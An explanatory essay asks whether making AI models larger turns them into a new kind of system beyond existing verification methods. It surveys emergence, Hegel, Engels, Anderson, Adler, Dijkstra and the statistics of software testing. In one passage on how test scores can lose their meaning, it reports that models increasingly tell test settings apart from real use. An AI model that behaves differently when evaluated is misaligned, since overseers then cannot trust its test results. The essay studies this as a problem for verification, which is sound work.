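# Can making a system larger turn it into a different kind of system that existing verification methods cannot handle?

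## What does the claim say, and what counts as verification?

Verification means showing that a system does what its makers specified. Engineers have verified computer programs for decades, using mathematical proof as well as ordinary testing. Developers, governments and users also want to know whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, behave as they should. Some people argue that the older methods cannot show this, because a sufficiently large model is a different kind of system, not just a larger program.

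That argument has two steps, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Increasing some quantity of a system turns it, at some point, into a system of a different kind.
2. The difference in kind makes the existing checks fail.

In his essay *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argues that growth in AI systems brings qualitatively new behaviour, following the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 "More Is Different". He concludes that extrapolating trends is "self-defeating" as a way to predict what comes next. His main evidence is four shifts in the history of machine learning, which he dates to around 1995, around 2015, 2020 and 2021. He concedes in a footnote that selection and recency probably bias the list. His conclusion covers only trend extrapolation, which is one way to check what a system will do, and the four shifts are not evidence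 about whether proofs fail too. David Manheim states the change of kind more bluntly in *AI is not software*, where he calls AI "a different type of thing".

### Programs, networks and what "scale" can refer to

A program is a sequence of instructions in a computer language. A program that calculates sales tax contains a line that multiplies the price by the rate, and anyone who wonders why the total is wrong can find that line.

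A neural network, by contrast, learns its behaviour from examples. It consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by the strength of its connection, adds up the results and passes a number on. These connection strengths, often called weights, make up nearly all of the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets their values. It gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across an enormous dataset.

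The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, contrasts this process with software engineering because the model learns from data and has no hand-written instructions for its tasks. It also calls the finished systems "software programmes", so we can't tell from the terminology alone whether a model is a new kind of object.

A language model is a neural network for text. Ordinary software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A short piece of code then picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. Developers first train the model to predict tokens in a vast collection of documents. They then train it further on chosen examples and by rewarding the outputs they want.

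*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) uses "scale" to mean three quantities: the number of parameters N, the dataset size D in tokens, and the compute C, or the amount of arithmetic used in training. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the same three. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so one pass through the data gives C ≈ 6ND. In *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, the research group Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from parameters and data where it can, and otherwise from the type and number of chips and how long they ran.

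A model's size depends on what is measured. Trinity-Large-Thinking, an open model from the start-up Arcee AI, has about 400 billion parameters, but according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*, it uses only about 13 billion of them on any given token. Someone who wanted to inspect the whole mechanism would have to examine all 400 billion, while someone paying for each answer would care more about the 13 billion. Training the base model took 2,048 chips and 33 days, or about 68,000 chip-days. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to NDTV's *China Launches World's Largest Open AI Model To Rival US Tech Giants*. That is seven times as many as Trinity has, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much more data or compute went into Kimi K3.

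Kaplan and colleagues' three quantities also leave out how many copies of a finished model run at once and how many people those copies affect, both of which can grow while the model itself stays small. Lawyers tend to worry about this sort of growth. McKenna and Hartzog (2023), in *Taking Scale Seriously in AI and Robotics Law*, call scale "an underspecified concept" and list a change in the affected population among its possible consequences.

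A claim about "large" models has to specify which quantity is large, and this is harder than it used to be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra compute during use, and less from model size alone. An apparent change of kind between a model from three years ago and one from this year may therefore reflect a change in training method rather than in size.

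The claim also has to specify which property would make the larger system a different kind of system. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak hypothesis, that a model's errors fall along a smooth curve as compute grows, from a strong one, that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly during that growth. They judge that evidence could refute only the weak hypothesis, because the strong one does not predict which abilities will emerge or when. The claim that growth produces a new kind of system is close to the strong hypothesis, and evidence can't refute it either until someone specifies which property will appear and when.

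### Specifications

A specification states what a system must do or must never do. *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (Symons and Horner, 2019) defines the verification problem as determining whether a given software system S satisfies a given specification H. It defines an error as a failure of S to satisfy H.

A system that does more than H requires is therefore not in error merely for doing so, even if the extra behaviour does harm. Symons and Horner's example is a rootkit, a tool that gives an administrator access to a machine and can also let an intruder in. By the same reasoning, a large model with an unexpected ability has failed verification only if the specification ruled that ability out. The surprise may be a good reason to rewrite the specification, but it does not by itself show that the verification method failed.

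Specialists in proof write the same relation as M ⊨ P, "M satisfies P", where M is the object to verify and P the property. Jeannette Wing explains in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) that they often add a description of the environment E and ask whether M satisfies P when it runs in E. For a device driver, E might be a model of the operating system. For a car, it is a street. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) calls this perhaps the most salient difference between verifying traditional software and verifying AI. The designer of a program can count on a known machine, while the designer of an AI system knows its surroundings only in part. This difference does not depend on scale, since a car controlled by a tiny network drives on the same street. A check can therefore fail on a large model for reasons that would also make it fail on a small one.

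In the textbook chapter *A Framework for Test and Analysis* (2008), Pezzè and Young distinguish verification, which checks an implementation against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what users really need. A tax program can match its specification and still calculate the wrong tax if the specification contains an outdated rate. Validation always involves human judgment, whereas a good specification should leave no room for dispute about whether a given behaviour is acceptable.

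This distinction is less clear for language models. Nobody has a precise specification of a helpful answer, and Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it may be impossible to write a formal specification for a learned component whose task resembles imitating a human. The argument about large models therefore needs a broad definition of verification as gathering evidence or proof that a system meets its specification, even if the specification is rough.

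### How the two steps come apart

Pezzè and Young give an example in which size alone makes a check impractical. One line of Java adds two whole numbers, each with 32 binary digits. Trying all 2³² × 2³² = 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs would prove the line correct, but Pezzè and Young estimate that this would take about 30,000 years at one nanosecond per test. The correct figure is roughly 585 years, since 2⁶⁴ is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, which is still far too long. If each input had only 8 binary digits, there would be 65,536 pairs, and the same test would finish in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

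The 32-digit adder is the same kind of object as the 8-digit one, and only one check has failed. A short argument about carrying digits, as in pencil-and-paper addition, covers adders of every width.

For the opposite case, suppose engineers replace a self-driving car's hand-written obstacle detector with a neural network. If replacing one component can ever count as a change of kind, this should be a good candidate. Seshia and colleagues consider the requirement that the car keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves. This requirement concerns the car and the objects around it, not any machine-learning component. After the swap, engineers can still check it in the same way on a test track with its own range-finders, and sensors on the car can still monitor it in traffic. The swap does invalidate any proof that relied on the details of the old code.

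Showing that a check stops working on large models is therefore not enough to show that they are a new kind of system. Anyone who does show this still has to say which checks stop working and why.

### Five ways of checking, and what each takes for granted

A developer can train a series of small models, plot their performance against size, and extend the curve to predict how a larger model will perform before building it. This method assumes that the relation between size and performance in the small models continues at the larger size, and that the plotted quantity, usually the error in predicting the next token, is a proxy for the behaviour people care about. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are optimistic about the method but grant that it exploits "strong assumptions".

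Formal verification is proof that a system meets its specification on every permitted input. Seshia and colleagues describe a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property in mathematical form, and returns yes or no. A no typically comes with an example of the failure. A yes gives stronger assurance than any finite number of tests. But the proof is about the two models, so it assumes that they match the real system and its surroundings, and that someone has been able to express the property mathematically.

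Inspecting the mechanism of a program means reading its code. For a neural network, it means interpretability, research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) compares this research to neuroscience. Anyone who inspects a mechanism assumes that it divides into parts a reader can understand, and that those parts produce the behaviour.

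Behavioural testing is a black-box method in which the tester supplies inputs and looks at outputs without examining the system's internals. Drawing conclusions about untested cases from tested ones assumes that the two sets are alike and that the system behaves under test as it does in use. Conventional software tests usually also assume that the same input gives the same output and that there is a definite right answer to compare it with. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) finds both of these further assumptions weak for language models, which generate text from probabilities. A toy model that draws its words at random can also give different outputs for the same input, so size is not the cause of that problem. Conventional testing still has some value, and *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) calls throwing it out completely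 "neither realistic nor necessary".

The remaining method is to review outputs, as when a lawyer reads a draft contract before sending it or a programmer reads a patch before merging it. This requires no theory of the system, but it assumes that the reviewer can recognise bad work and keeps looking for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites early evidence that reliance on AI tools can encourage "automation bias", a tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

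Of the five checks, only prediction from smaller versions depends on an assumption about size itself. Growth can still make the other four unusable, but only by making one of a check's assumptions false or by making the check require too many resources.

### What "defeats" can mean

Some verification methods are impossible in principle. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. Pezzè and Young point out that almost every interesting property of a program's behaviour contains this problem. The theorem guarantees that any given method fails on at least one program, but it does not establish how many others the method handles well. The limit applies to the class of all programs, including short ones, so it does not come from growth and is poor support for the idea that models became uncheckable by getting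 larger.

Far more often, as with the adder, the method would work in principle but takes too much computation to use. Symons and Horner ask that the computation a verification method needs grow less than exponentially with the size of the system, and that the method finish in finite time, preferably one "we care to wait". Testing every path through a program fails the first requirement even for small programs. Unlike a limit proved by a theorem, this kind of limit can ease when computers get faster or somebody finds a better argument, as with the carried digits.

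A method can also run in the usual time and at the usual cost but give an answer that no longer means what it did. An exam score is evidence of skill only if the candidate has not seen the questions beforehand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes tests whose questions had already appeared in a model's training data, and it reports that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use. In both cases, the score looks like any earlier score. A model could score 90% by working out the answers or because it had met them in training, and to learn which, someone has to examine the test, for instance by writing new questions.

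## When does a difference of degree become a difference of kind?

The idea that enough growth produces a new kind of thing is much older than computing. Its best-known source is the German philosopher Hegel's *Science of Logic*, published in the 1810s. In its section on what he calls measure, Hegel argues that everything has a size or amount that belongs to its nature. The amount can vary within some range without changing what the thing is, but beyond that range the thing ceases to exist and something else takes its place.

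Hegel pictures the amount as moving along a line with nodes on it. Between nodes only the amount changes, but at a node the quality changes too, which he calls a leap. *On rupture, closure and dialectic* (Burbidge, 1997) quotes a passage in which he gives the example of freezing, where cooling water does not harden little by little until it is ice. Hegel also criticises people who explain such a change by calling it gradual. Reporting that the temperature fell by one degree an hour does not explain why the water turned solid.

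McTaggart (1910) argues in *A Commentary on Hegel's Logic* that Hegel skipped a step. Hegel starts from a quantity with a quality attached to it, then assumes that changing the quantity far enough destroys the thing's nature. Arguments about AI can have the same gap. Every language model has a parameter count, but it doesn't follow that some count would make it something other than a language model.

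### Engels and the undefined "quality"

Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, turned Hegel's idea into a law of nature. In his unfinished *Dialectics of Nature*, the law is that qualitative changes can occur only through the addition or subtraction of matter or energy. The web page *Engel's three laws of dialectic* reports no passage in which Hegel himself names the idea as one of three laws of dialectic.

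Engels rules out a change of quality without a change of quantity. The argument about large models depends on the converse, that a big enough change of quantity will bring a change of quality, and he does not show this. For example, a rope doubled in length is still a rope, which is consistent with his law.

Most of Engels's examples come from physics and chemistry. The wire in an electric lamp needs a minimum current before it glows. Oxygen with three atoms in each molecule, instead of the usual two, is ozone, which smells and reacts differently. In the paraffins, a family of compounds that begins with methane and ethane, each member has one more carbon atom and two more hydrogen atoms than the last, and Engels considers each qualitatively different from the one before.

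The standard objection is that Engels never states what counts as a new quality, so almost any change can be made to fit his law. The first five paraffins, for example, boil at about −162, −89, −42, −1 and 36 °C. One chemist could call them five kinds of substance, another could call them one kind with a steadily rising boiling point, and the law gives no way to decide who is right.

Engels's treatment of isomers further weakens his law that changes in quantity become changes in quality. Butane comes in two forms with the same atoms in different arrangements, which looks like a change of quality with no change in the number of atoms. Engels counts this in favour of the law too, because the number of atoms determines how many arrangements are possible. The law therefore doesn't exclude much, since it allows a new quality whether or not atoms are added.

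Engels expected critics to call the law trivial. He replied that formulating it in general form was a historic achievement, and compared his critics to Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who had spoken prose all his life without knowing it. This reply addresses people who say they already knew the law, but it doesn't explain what observation would count against it.

Engels believed that quantity turns into quality, but he did not think a new quality makes prediction impossible. People who use his idea today tend to miss this. He was proud that chemists could predict the properties of the next unknown member of a series from the known ones. He also celebrated Dmitri Mendeleyev, who described an undiscovered element from a gap in the periodic table a few years before another chemist found it and named it gallium.

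The anthropologist Robert Carneiro later defended a narrower version in *The transition from quantity to quality* (Carneiro, 2000). In his account, the growing quantity is usually population, and a society's structure changes once that quantity passes a threshold. This improves on Engels because archaeologists can look for evidence of both. For instance, excavations of early settlements suggest that communities reorganised quickly once they exceeded roughly 500 people, developing elites and special places for ritual.

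Even then, the growth may not be the cause. A statistical comparison of past societies tested 17 possible drivers of social complexity and found the strongest support for a combination of farming productivity and military technology. Better farming could produce both a larger population and a new social structure.

### What Anderson conceded and what he denied

Physicists came to the idea by a different route. In his 1972 article *More Is Different*, Philip Anderson accepts the reductionist view that the same fundamental laws control all matter, including minds and bodies, which he treats as settled among most working scientists. But he rejects the further claim, which he calls constructionist, that someone who knew these laws could use them to reconstruct the universe.

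Anderson thinks this project fails because of scale and complexity. The behaviour of large aggregates of particles cannot be simply extrapolated from the behaviour of a few, and he writes in *More is different* that "entirely new properties" appear at each level of complexity. In a later interview, Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Philip W. Anderson*, he described the article as an early attack on naive reductionism.

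His argument depends on broken symmetry. A law has a symmetry when some change, such as swapping left and right, makes no difference to it. A system breaks the symmetry when it settles into a state that favours left or right, although the laws governing it favour neither.

Anderson starts with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with three hydrogen atoms at the base and a nitrogen atom at the top. Quantum mechanics allows the nitrogen to pass through the base to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second. An undisturbed ammonia molecule is therefore symmetric between the two sides, as the laws of physics are. Heavier molecules of the same shape flip more slowly. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, is either left-handed or right-handed and in practice never flips.

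A chemist describing sugar therefore needs a property, handedness, that isn't needed to describe the lowest-energy state of ammonia. The laws permit both hands and do not determine which one a given molecule has. Less symmetry also tends to mean more complicated rules. Teaching notes from the University of Warwick compare kicking a football, which is easy to predict, with kicking a rugby ball, which can go in many directions depending on where the foot hits it.

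Two features of the example bear on large AI models. First, the flipping rate falls step by step from ammonia to sugar, so a new description can become the right one even though there is no exact size at which it does. Second, Anderson disputes that we can deduce a system's properties from its parts, but a property that nobody could have worked out from the fundamental laws may be very easy to measure once it exists. Chemists can tell which hand a sugar solution has by shining polarised light through it and seeing which way the light turns.

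### Adler's four cases

In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (1967), the American philosopher Mortimer Adler sorted differences into types, which neither Engels nor Anderson did. He asked whether human beings differ from other animals in degree or in kind, and found more than two possible answers.

- A difference of degree means that two things have more or less of the same property. A 30-metre rope and a 3-metre rope differ in this way.
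- An apparent difference of kind is a difference of degree with a wide gap and nothing in the middle. If a shop sells only 2-centimetre nails and 20-centimetre nails, its customers may think of them as two kinds of object, but a factory could make every length in between.
- A superficial difference of kind is a real one that rests on a difference of degree passing a threshold. Ice keeps its shape and water does not, and the underlying difference is in how much energy the molecules have.
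- A radical difference of kind rests on a factor that one thing has and the other lacks altogether. A motorcycle has an engine, and no amount of extra bicycle adds up to one.

Adler thought the hard part was choosing between the last two. If having a brain past some threshold of size or complexity is enough to explain human speech and abstract thought, humans differ from other animals in kind, but only superficially. If it is not enough, humans must have something else that other animals lack.

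On Adler's definitions, growth alone can produce at most a superficial difference in kind. If a model became a new kind of thing because its parameter count passed a threshold, the difference is superficial by definition. The word is slightly misleading, because a superficial difference can be important, as the one between ice and water is. A radical difference would require a new factor to have entered while the model was growing, and that factor, not the growth, would be the cause.

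A superficial difference of kind is less of a problem for verification than it sounds, because it comes with an underlying quantity that someone can measure. Drivers can't see black ice, for example, but they can check whether it's cold enough for ice to form. Verification is harder if nobody knows which quantity matters or where the threshold is, but that is a gap in our knowledge of the system, which research can reduce.

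A difference of degree between AI models can easily look like a difference of kind, because developers train only a few sizes. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, came in versions with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters and none in between. If the larger version seems like a different kind of system, part of the reason may be that nobody has observed versions of intermediate size.

### The heap

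An old puzzle seems to undermine the idea that a difference of degree can become a difference of kind. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one. If we apply this rule a million times, it follows that a million grains are not a heap either. By the same reasoning, adding one parameter never changes what kind of thing a model is, so no number of parameters can.

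Hegel discusses the version in which someone pulls hairs out of a head one at a time. He says the person who keeps answering "that makes no difference" has forgotten that insignificant amounts add up. He compares this to spending a fortune in payments that are each too small to notice, until the purse is empty.

The purse is an easier case than the head, because it is empty at exactly zero coins, while nobody can name the hair whose loss makes a man bald. But the reasoning about the heap fails in both cases. If it worked, it would also prove that noon is no brighter than midnight, since no single second of the evening makes it dark. That conclusion is false, so some step in the reasoning must be wrong, though philosophers still disagree about which one.

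So a sceptic can't refute the claim about large models just by demanding the exact parameter count at which they change. But a clear difference between the two ends of a series doesn't show that there was a leap in the middle. Engels describes the points at which bodies change state as exactly fixed, but he also writes in his notes that dialectics "knows no hard and fast lines". A particular system may have a sharp threshold or change gradually, and someone has to examine it to find out which.

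### Emergence, weak and strong

Scientists now discuss most of this under the name of emergence, which they use in several senses. The broadest is novelty. In *Emergence*, a long review, the physicist McKenzie (2025) gives the example of a piece of gold, which is shiny although a single gold atom is not. He defines emergence by novelty and lists other features that people associate with the word, including discontinuity and unpredictability. He concludes that nobody has shown any of these to be necessary or sufficient for novelty.

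Large models certainly have emergent properties in this sense, but so does every spreadsheet program, since no single instruction in it sorts a column. Emergence of this kind is too common to explain why a verification method would fail.

Philosophers distinguish weak emergence from strong emergence. In his 2006 essay "Strong and Weak Emergence", David Chalmers calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from truths about the parts. It is weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the rules the parts follow. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case of strong emergence.

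Even if consciousness is strongly emergent, the outputs of a language model are not. The network does arithmetic on stored numbers. Anyone with those numbers, the input and the random draws used to pick each token could in principle work out the output by hand, given enough time.

Mark Bedau defines weak emergence more precisely, as behaviour of the whole that follows from the rules for the parts but can be derived only by simulating the system step by step. A standard example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. One starting pattern of only five live cells keeps changing in a disorderly way for 1,103 steps before it settles down. This is not apparent from the five cells, and people discovered it by running the pattern.

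If large models are weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, no shortcut can predict their behaviour without running them. That would be a serious problem for some kinds of proof and prediction, but not for behavioural testing, which consists of running the system. However, the example has five live cells and two rules, so weak emergence is not unique to large systems.

### A shorter description that still predicts

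In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue for a stricter standard, under which a system shows emergence only if a new, shorter description can predict its behavior without most of the underlying detail. Their main example is fluid dynamics, which describes a fluid using a few bulk properties instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. They interpret Anderson's claim that "more is different" in the same way, taking the difference to be in the variables and rules that describe the system.

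On this view, a sudden jump is neither necessary nor sufficient. The sharp rises in benchmark scores that many AI researchers call emergent would not qualify by themselves. A program can do nothing useful until somebody writes its final line and then work perfectly, but Krakauer and colleagues point out that this discontinuity doesn't make the improvement emergent.

They also separate two sources of complex behaviour. In "knowledge-out" emergence, many simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce structure that nobody put in. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system has absorbed a great deal of structure from a complex environment. Examples include brains, economies and language models, which absorb their structure from human text.

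When a heap of identical atoms starts to do something complicated, the complexity must come from how the atoms interact, but a language model's complicated behaviour may come from the text it was trained on. Behaviour alone is therefore not enough to show that a model has reorganised itself, and a researcher has to look inside the model for the new variables.

Such variables can also appear even when a system does not grow. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that was trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello and seems to have formed an internal picture of the board. They call the evidence incomplete, partly because another study found that the internal picture was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb.

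Their definition has a consequence that is awkward for the argument about large models. Emergence in this strict sense ought to make a system easier to check. Take a sealed 10-litre tank with one mole of gas in it, or about 6 × 10²³ molecules. An engineer wants to know whether the pressure will stay below 4 bar if the tank heats up to 400 kelvin (127 °C). The gas law gives

P = nRT / V = (1 × 8.314 × 400) / 0.01 ≈ 333,000 pascals,

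or about 3.3 bar, so the tank passes. Tracking the molecules would take six numbers for each one, three for position and three for momentum, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers in all.

Checking a gas against a single calculated pressure becomes more reliable as the number of molecules, N, grows, because random fluctuations shrink relative to the average, roughly as 1/√N. With 100 molecules, the fluctuations are around 10 per cent, so the calculated pressure would be a poor guide. With 10²² molecules, they are around one part in 100 billion.

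We can use the gas law to verify that a gas meets a specification about pressure, but not that every molecule stays below a certain speed. Many requirements for AI systems resemble the second specification. For example, a developer may want a model never to reveal a dangerous recipe, even once in a million conversations. An accurate theory of the model's average behaviour would not be enough to verify this.

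The more basic difficulty is that nobody has a short theory of language models comparable to the gas laws. Krakauer and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic, which found that faithfully describing a model's mechanism apparently requires an enormous causal graph, even in relatively simple contexts. If no shorter description is possible, the model has not become a new kind of system by the strict definition, and it would be hard to inspect because emergence is absent.

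### Steinhardt's four examples

Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's idea to machine learning in a January 2022 post, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, and "phase transition" only for sharp ones. In one of his examples, 10,000 cars might get along a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 at once could take over an hour.

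He bases his case on four shifts in machine learning, each involving a different quantity. The first is storage, which fell in price from over $100,000 per gigabyte in 1981 to about $9,000 in 1990. This made it practical to learn translation from millions of sentences instead of writing rules. The second is computing power and data, which let deep neural networks overtake simpler methods that had worked better at small scale.

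His third shift is the ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3 to do a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt. On one translation measure, GPT-3's score rose from 5 to 25 between versions with about 100 million and 400 million parameters. The fourth is "grokking", in which a network memorizes its training examples long before it does well on new ones. After about 1,000 training steps, its score is perfect on the training examples and close to zero on new ones. If training continues, its score on new examples starts to climb at around 100,000 steps and is nearly perfect by a million.

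Only the third of these examples compares a smaller model with a larger one. When storage and computing power increased, researchers switched to another method, and no model grew into a different kind of model. In grokking, the number of training steps grows while the number of parameters stays the same. The examples make a good case that increasing something often leads to surprises in machine learning, but they are much weaker evidence that making a particular model larger turns it into a different kind of model.

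Steinhardt recommended replacing some trend extrapolation with the kind of reasoning he associates with philosophy. A commenter objected that all of Steinhardt's evidence for qualitative change came from the empirical approach he was criticising, and that he gave no case in which philosophical reasoning had predicted better. The commenter thought Steinhardt had shown, at most, that such changes are hard to predict. Steinhardt replied that he didn't consider either approach superior. He thought most of the field gave empirical evidence about 95 per cent of the weight, and he wanted something closer to an even split.

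The commenter's objection is a good one, and it can be taken further. Steinhardt extrapolates from the dates of his four examples to forecast that trends will break more and more often, so if extrapolation is untrustworthy, his forecast is too.

He later added a list of examples from other sciences, including gecko feet, cities and operating systems, to show that emergence is common enough to expect by default. One reader pointed out the resemblance to Hegel and Engels. His list has the same weakness as their argument, since it is easy to add examples when nobody has to state what counts as a qualitative change.

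### Three tests for a change of kind

These writers don't share a definition of "kind", but between them they suggest three tests for whether a system has become a different kind of system. To apply the tests, someone must first name the quantity that grew and the supposedly new property.

1. **A sharp threshold.** Plot the property against the quantity and look for a narrow range in which it changes far more than it does elsewhere. There must be enough measurements in that range to rule out a mere gap between sizes.
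2. **New explanatory variables.** Look for a short list of variables that were useless or undefined for the smaller system and that predict the larger one without reference to most of its parts.
3. **A factor wholly absent before.** Identify something that the smaller system lacked completely, and show that more of what it already had could not account for it.

The tests can give different answers about the same change, as a few familiar cases show.

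| Change | Sharp threshold | New explanatory variables | Factor wholly absent before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water cools and freezes | Yes | Yes, such as rigidity | No |
| A few gas molecules become a tankful | No | Yes, such as a steady pressure | No |
| Small molecules give way to sugar-sized ones | No | Yes, handedness | No |
| An adder grows from 8 digits to 32 | No | No | No |
| A bicycle gets an engine | No, the engine is there or it isn't | Yes, such as fuel level | Yes |

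The bicycle is the only case that passes the third test, and the only one in which somebody added a new part. For language models, the third test is the hardest to carry out, because a score of zero on an exam can mean either that an ability is missing or that it is too weak for the exam to detect. The second test is difficult too, because, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge, no theory yet distinguishes the tasks a model can master just by getting larger from those that require a change in its internal structure.

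## How has size alone defeated checking in programs and bridges?

Enlarging an adder from 8 bits to 32 meets none of the three tests for a change of kind, but it makes exhaustive testing impractical. Programmers and structural engineers have faced many cases like this, and people died in some of them. In most cases, someone later found another way to check the system.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that two things are "utterly incomparable" if they differ in some respect by a factor of a hundred or more. He wanted to teach people to write large programs, but any example short enough to print is a small program, and he thought this difference in size would ruin the lesson.

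He compares a baby who crawls at one mile an hour with a jet that flies at a thousand, each of which can do things the other can't. He also describes searching a telephone directory for a number to find out whose it is. In his small village he only had to scan a few columns, but in a large city it would be a major job.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because a baby and a jet differ in much more than speed. The directory is a better example because only the number of entries grows, but the difficulty comes from how the entries are ordered. If a publisher sorts a million entries by number instead of by name, a reader can find any number in about 20 looks by repeatedly opening the remaining pages in the middle.

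Dijkstra's technical example is a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers in a computer at his university. There are 2⁵⁴ possible pairs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁶. One multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying every pair would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a negligible fraction of these multiplications in its lifetime, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody knew which ones would come up.

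Faster hardware has since made this test possible. At a billion multiplications a second, one machine would take about seven months and a thousand machines five hours. But processors now multiply 64-bit numbers, which have 2¹²⁸ possible pairs. A billion of the same machines would take about ten trillion years to test them all.

Dijkstra concluded that the only hope of convincingly showing that such a mechanism is correct is to use its internal structure rather than treat it as a black box. He thought the same about programs, and gave the example of a program that starts with some number and keeps applying the same rule to it until the result has a certain property, such as being divisible by 7. He proves that after n repetitions the program holds the nth number in the sequence and that no earlier number had the property. He does this by showing that the claim is true before the first repetition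 and that, if it is true after n repetitions, it is also true after n + 1. The same proof works whether the loop runs twice or a billion times.

He admitted that the length of the written-out proof infuriated him, and that a programmer who had to supply one for every simple loop would never finish a program of any size. But large programs need very reliable parts. If each of N components is correct with probability p, Dijkstra estimates the probability that the whole program is correct as

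P = p^N.

With p = 0.999, the result falls quickly as the number of components grows:

| Components (N) | Probability that the whole program is correct |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 |

The program in the last row has more components than the one in the first, but they are of the same kind and just as likely to be correct. For a program of 10,000 components to have a 90 per cent chance of being correct, each component would need a probability of about 0.99999 of being correct. The formula assumes that errors in different components are independent, so it underestimates the chance of correctness for programs whose errors cluster in a few bad components.

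### Counting paths

A path is one complete route through the branches of a program. If a program has M lines and a two-way branch every N lines on average, Symons and Horner count 2^(M/N) paths. A program of 1,000 lines is very short (Linux has at least a million), but with a branch every 10 lines it has 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, paths. At one path per second, testing them all would take about 3 trillion times the age of the universe. If each test took as long as light takes to cross a metre, the full set would still take about 10,000 times the age of the universe.

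The number of paths overstates the work of testing whenever the branches don't affect each other. If an order form has 100 tick-boxes and each adds one line to the invoice, the program behind it has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. But if a programmer reads the code and confirms that no line depends on any other box, 200 tests, two for each box, are enough.

Model checking saves work in this way automatically. A model checker is a program that searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks the specification. It can describe a huge set of states with a single formula instead of visiting them one at a time. Symons and Horner report that model checkers have verified circuits with at least 10⁵⁰ states.

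Two systems of the same size can differ enormously in how hard they are to check, because symmetry saves more work in some than in others. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, considers networks of identical components. If every component connects to every other, a checker can treat arrangements that differ only in which component is which as the same. For ten components, this can cut the work by a factor of up to 3.6 million. If the components form a ring, the saving is only about tenfold, and if the system has no symmetry, there is no saving.

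Symons and Horner set five requirements for a general method. The effort it takes should grow more slowly than exponentially, and it should give an answer in finite time. It should also work without inspiration, be something a computer can carry out, and handle programs that run at the same time. They judge that testing fails the first two requirements and that model checking meets all five for some systems.

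Symons and Horner then offer a proof that no method can meet all five in every case. In logic, a model of a specification is any mathematical structure in which all the specification's statements are true. They require a verifier to match every model of the specification to some model of the program. A theorem of Löwenheim and Skolem implies that a specification that includes basic arithmetic has infinitely many different models. If each match takes some minimum time, the verifier never finishes.

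The weak step is the assumption that a verifier must check the models one at a time, but Dijkstra's argument about the loop settles infinitely many cases at once. A reviewer objected that the extra models are exotic structures outside what people normally mean by arithmetic. Symons and Horner reply that they want to cover every possible specification, though they concede that probably no practising researcher has a goal that general. Their proof, like Turing's, also applies to very short programs, so it can't explain why larger ones would be harder to verify.

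### What a run without failures shows

Testers who can't try every case try some of them and estimate the rest. Suppose a system fails on each run with probability p, and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5 per cent for some value of p, then n clean runs rule that value out with 95 per cent confidence. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small p,

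p ≈ ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

A thousand clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 0.3 per cent. Testers need three million clean runs to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

Some industries demand far more than this. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) quotes a requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. By the same rule, demonstrating this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) uses a requirement ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would be expected only after 114 years, and a sound estimate needs more than one failure.

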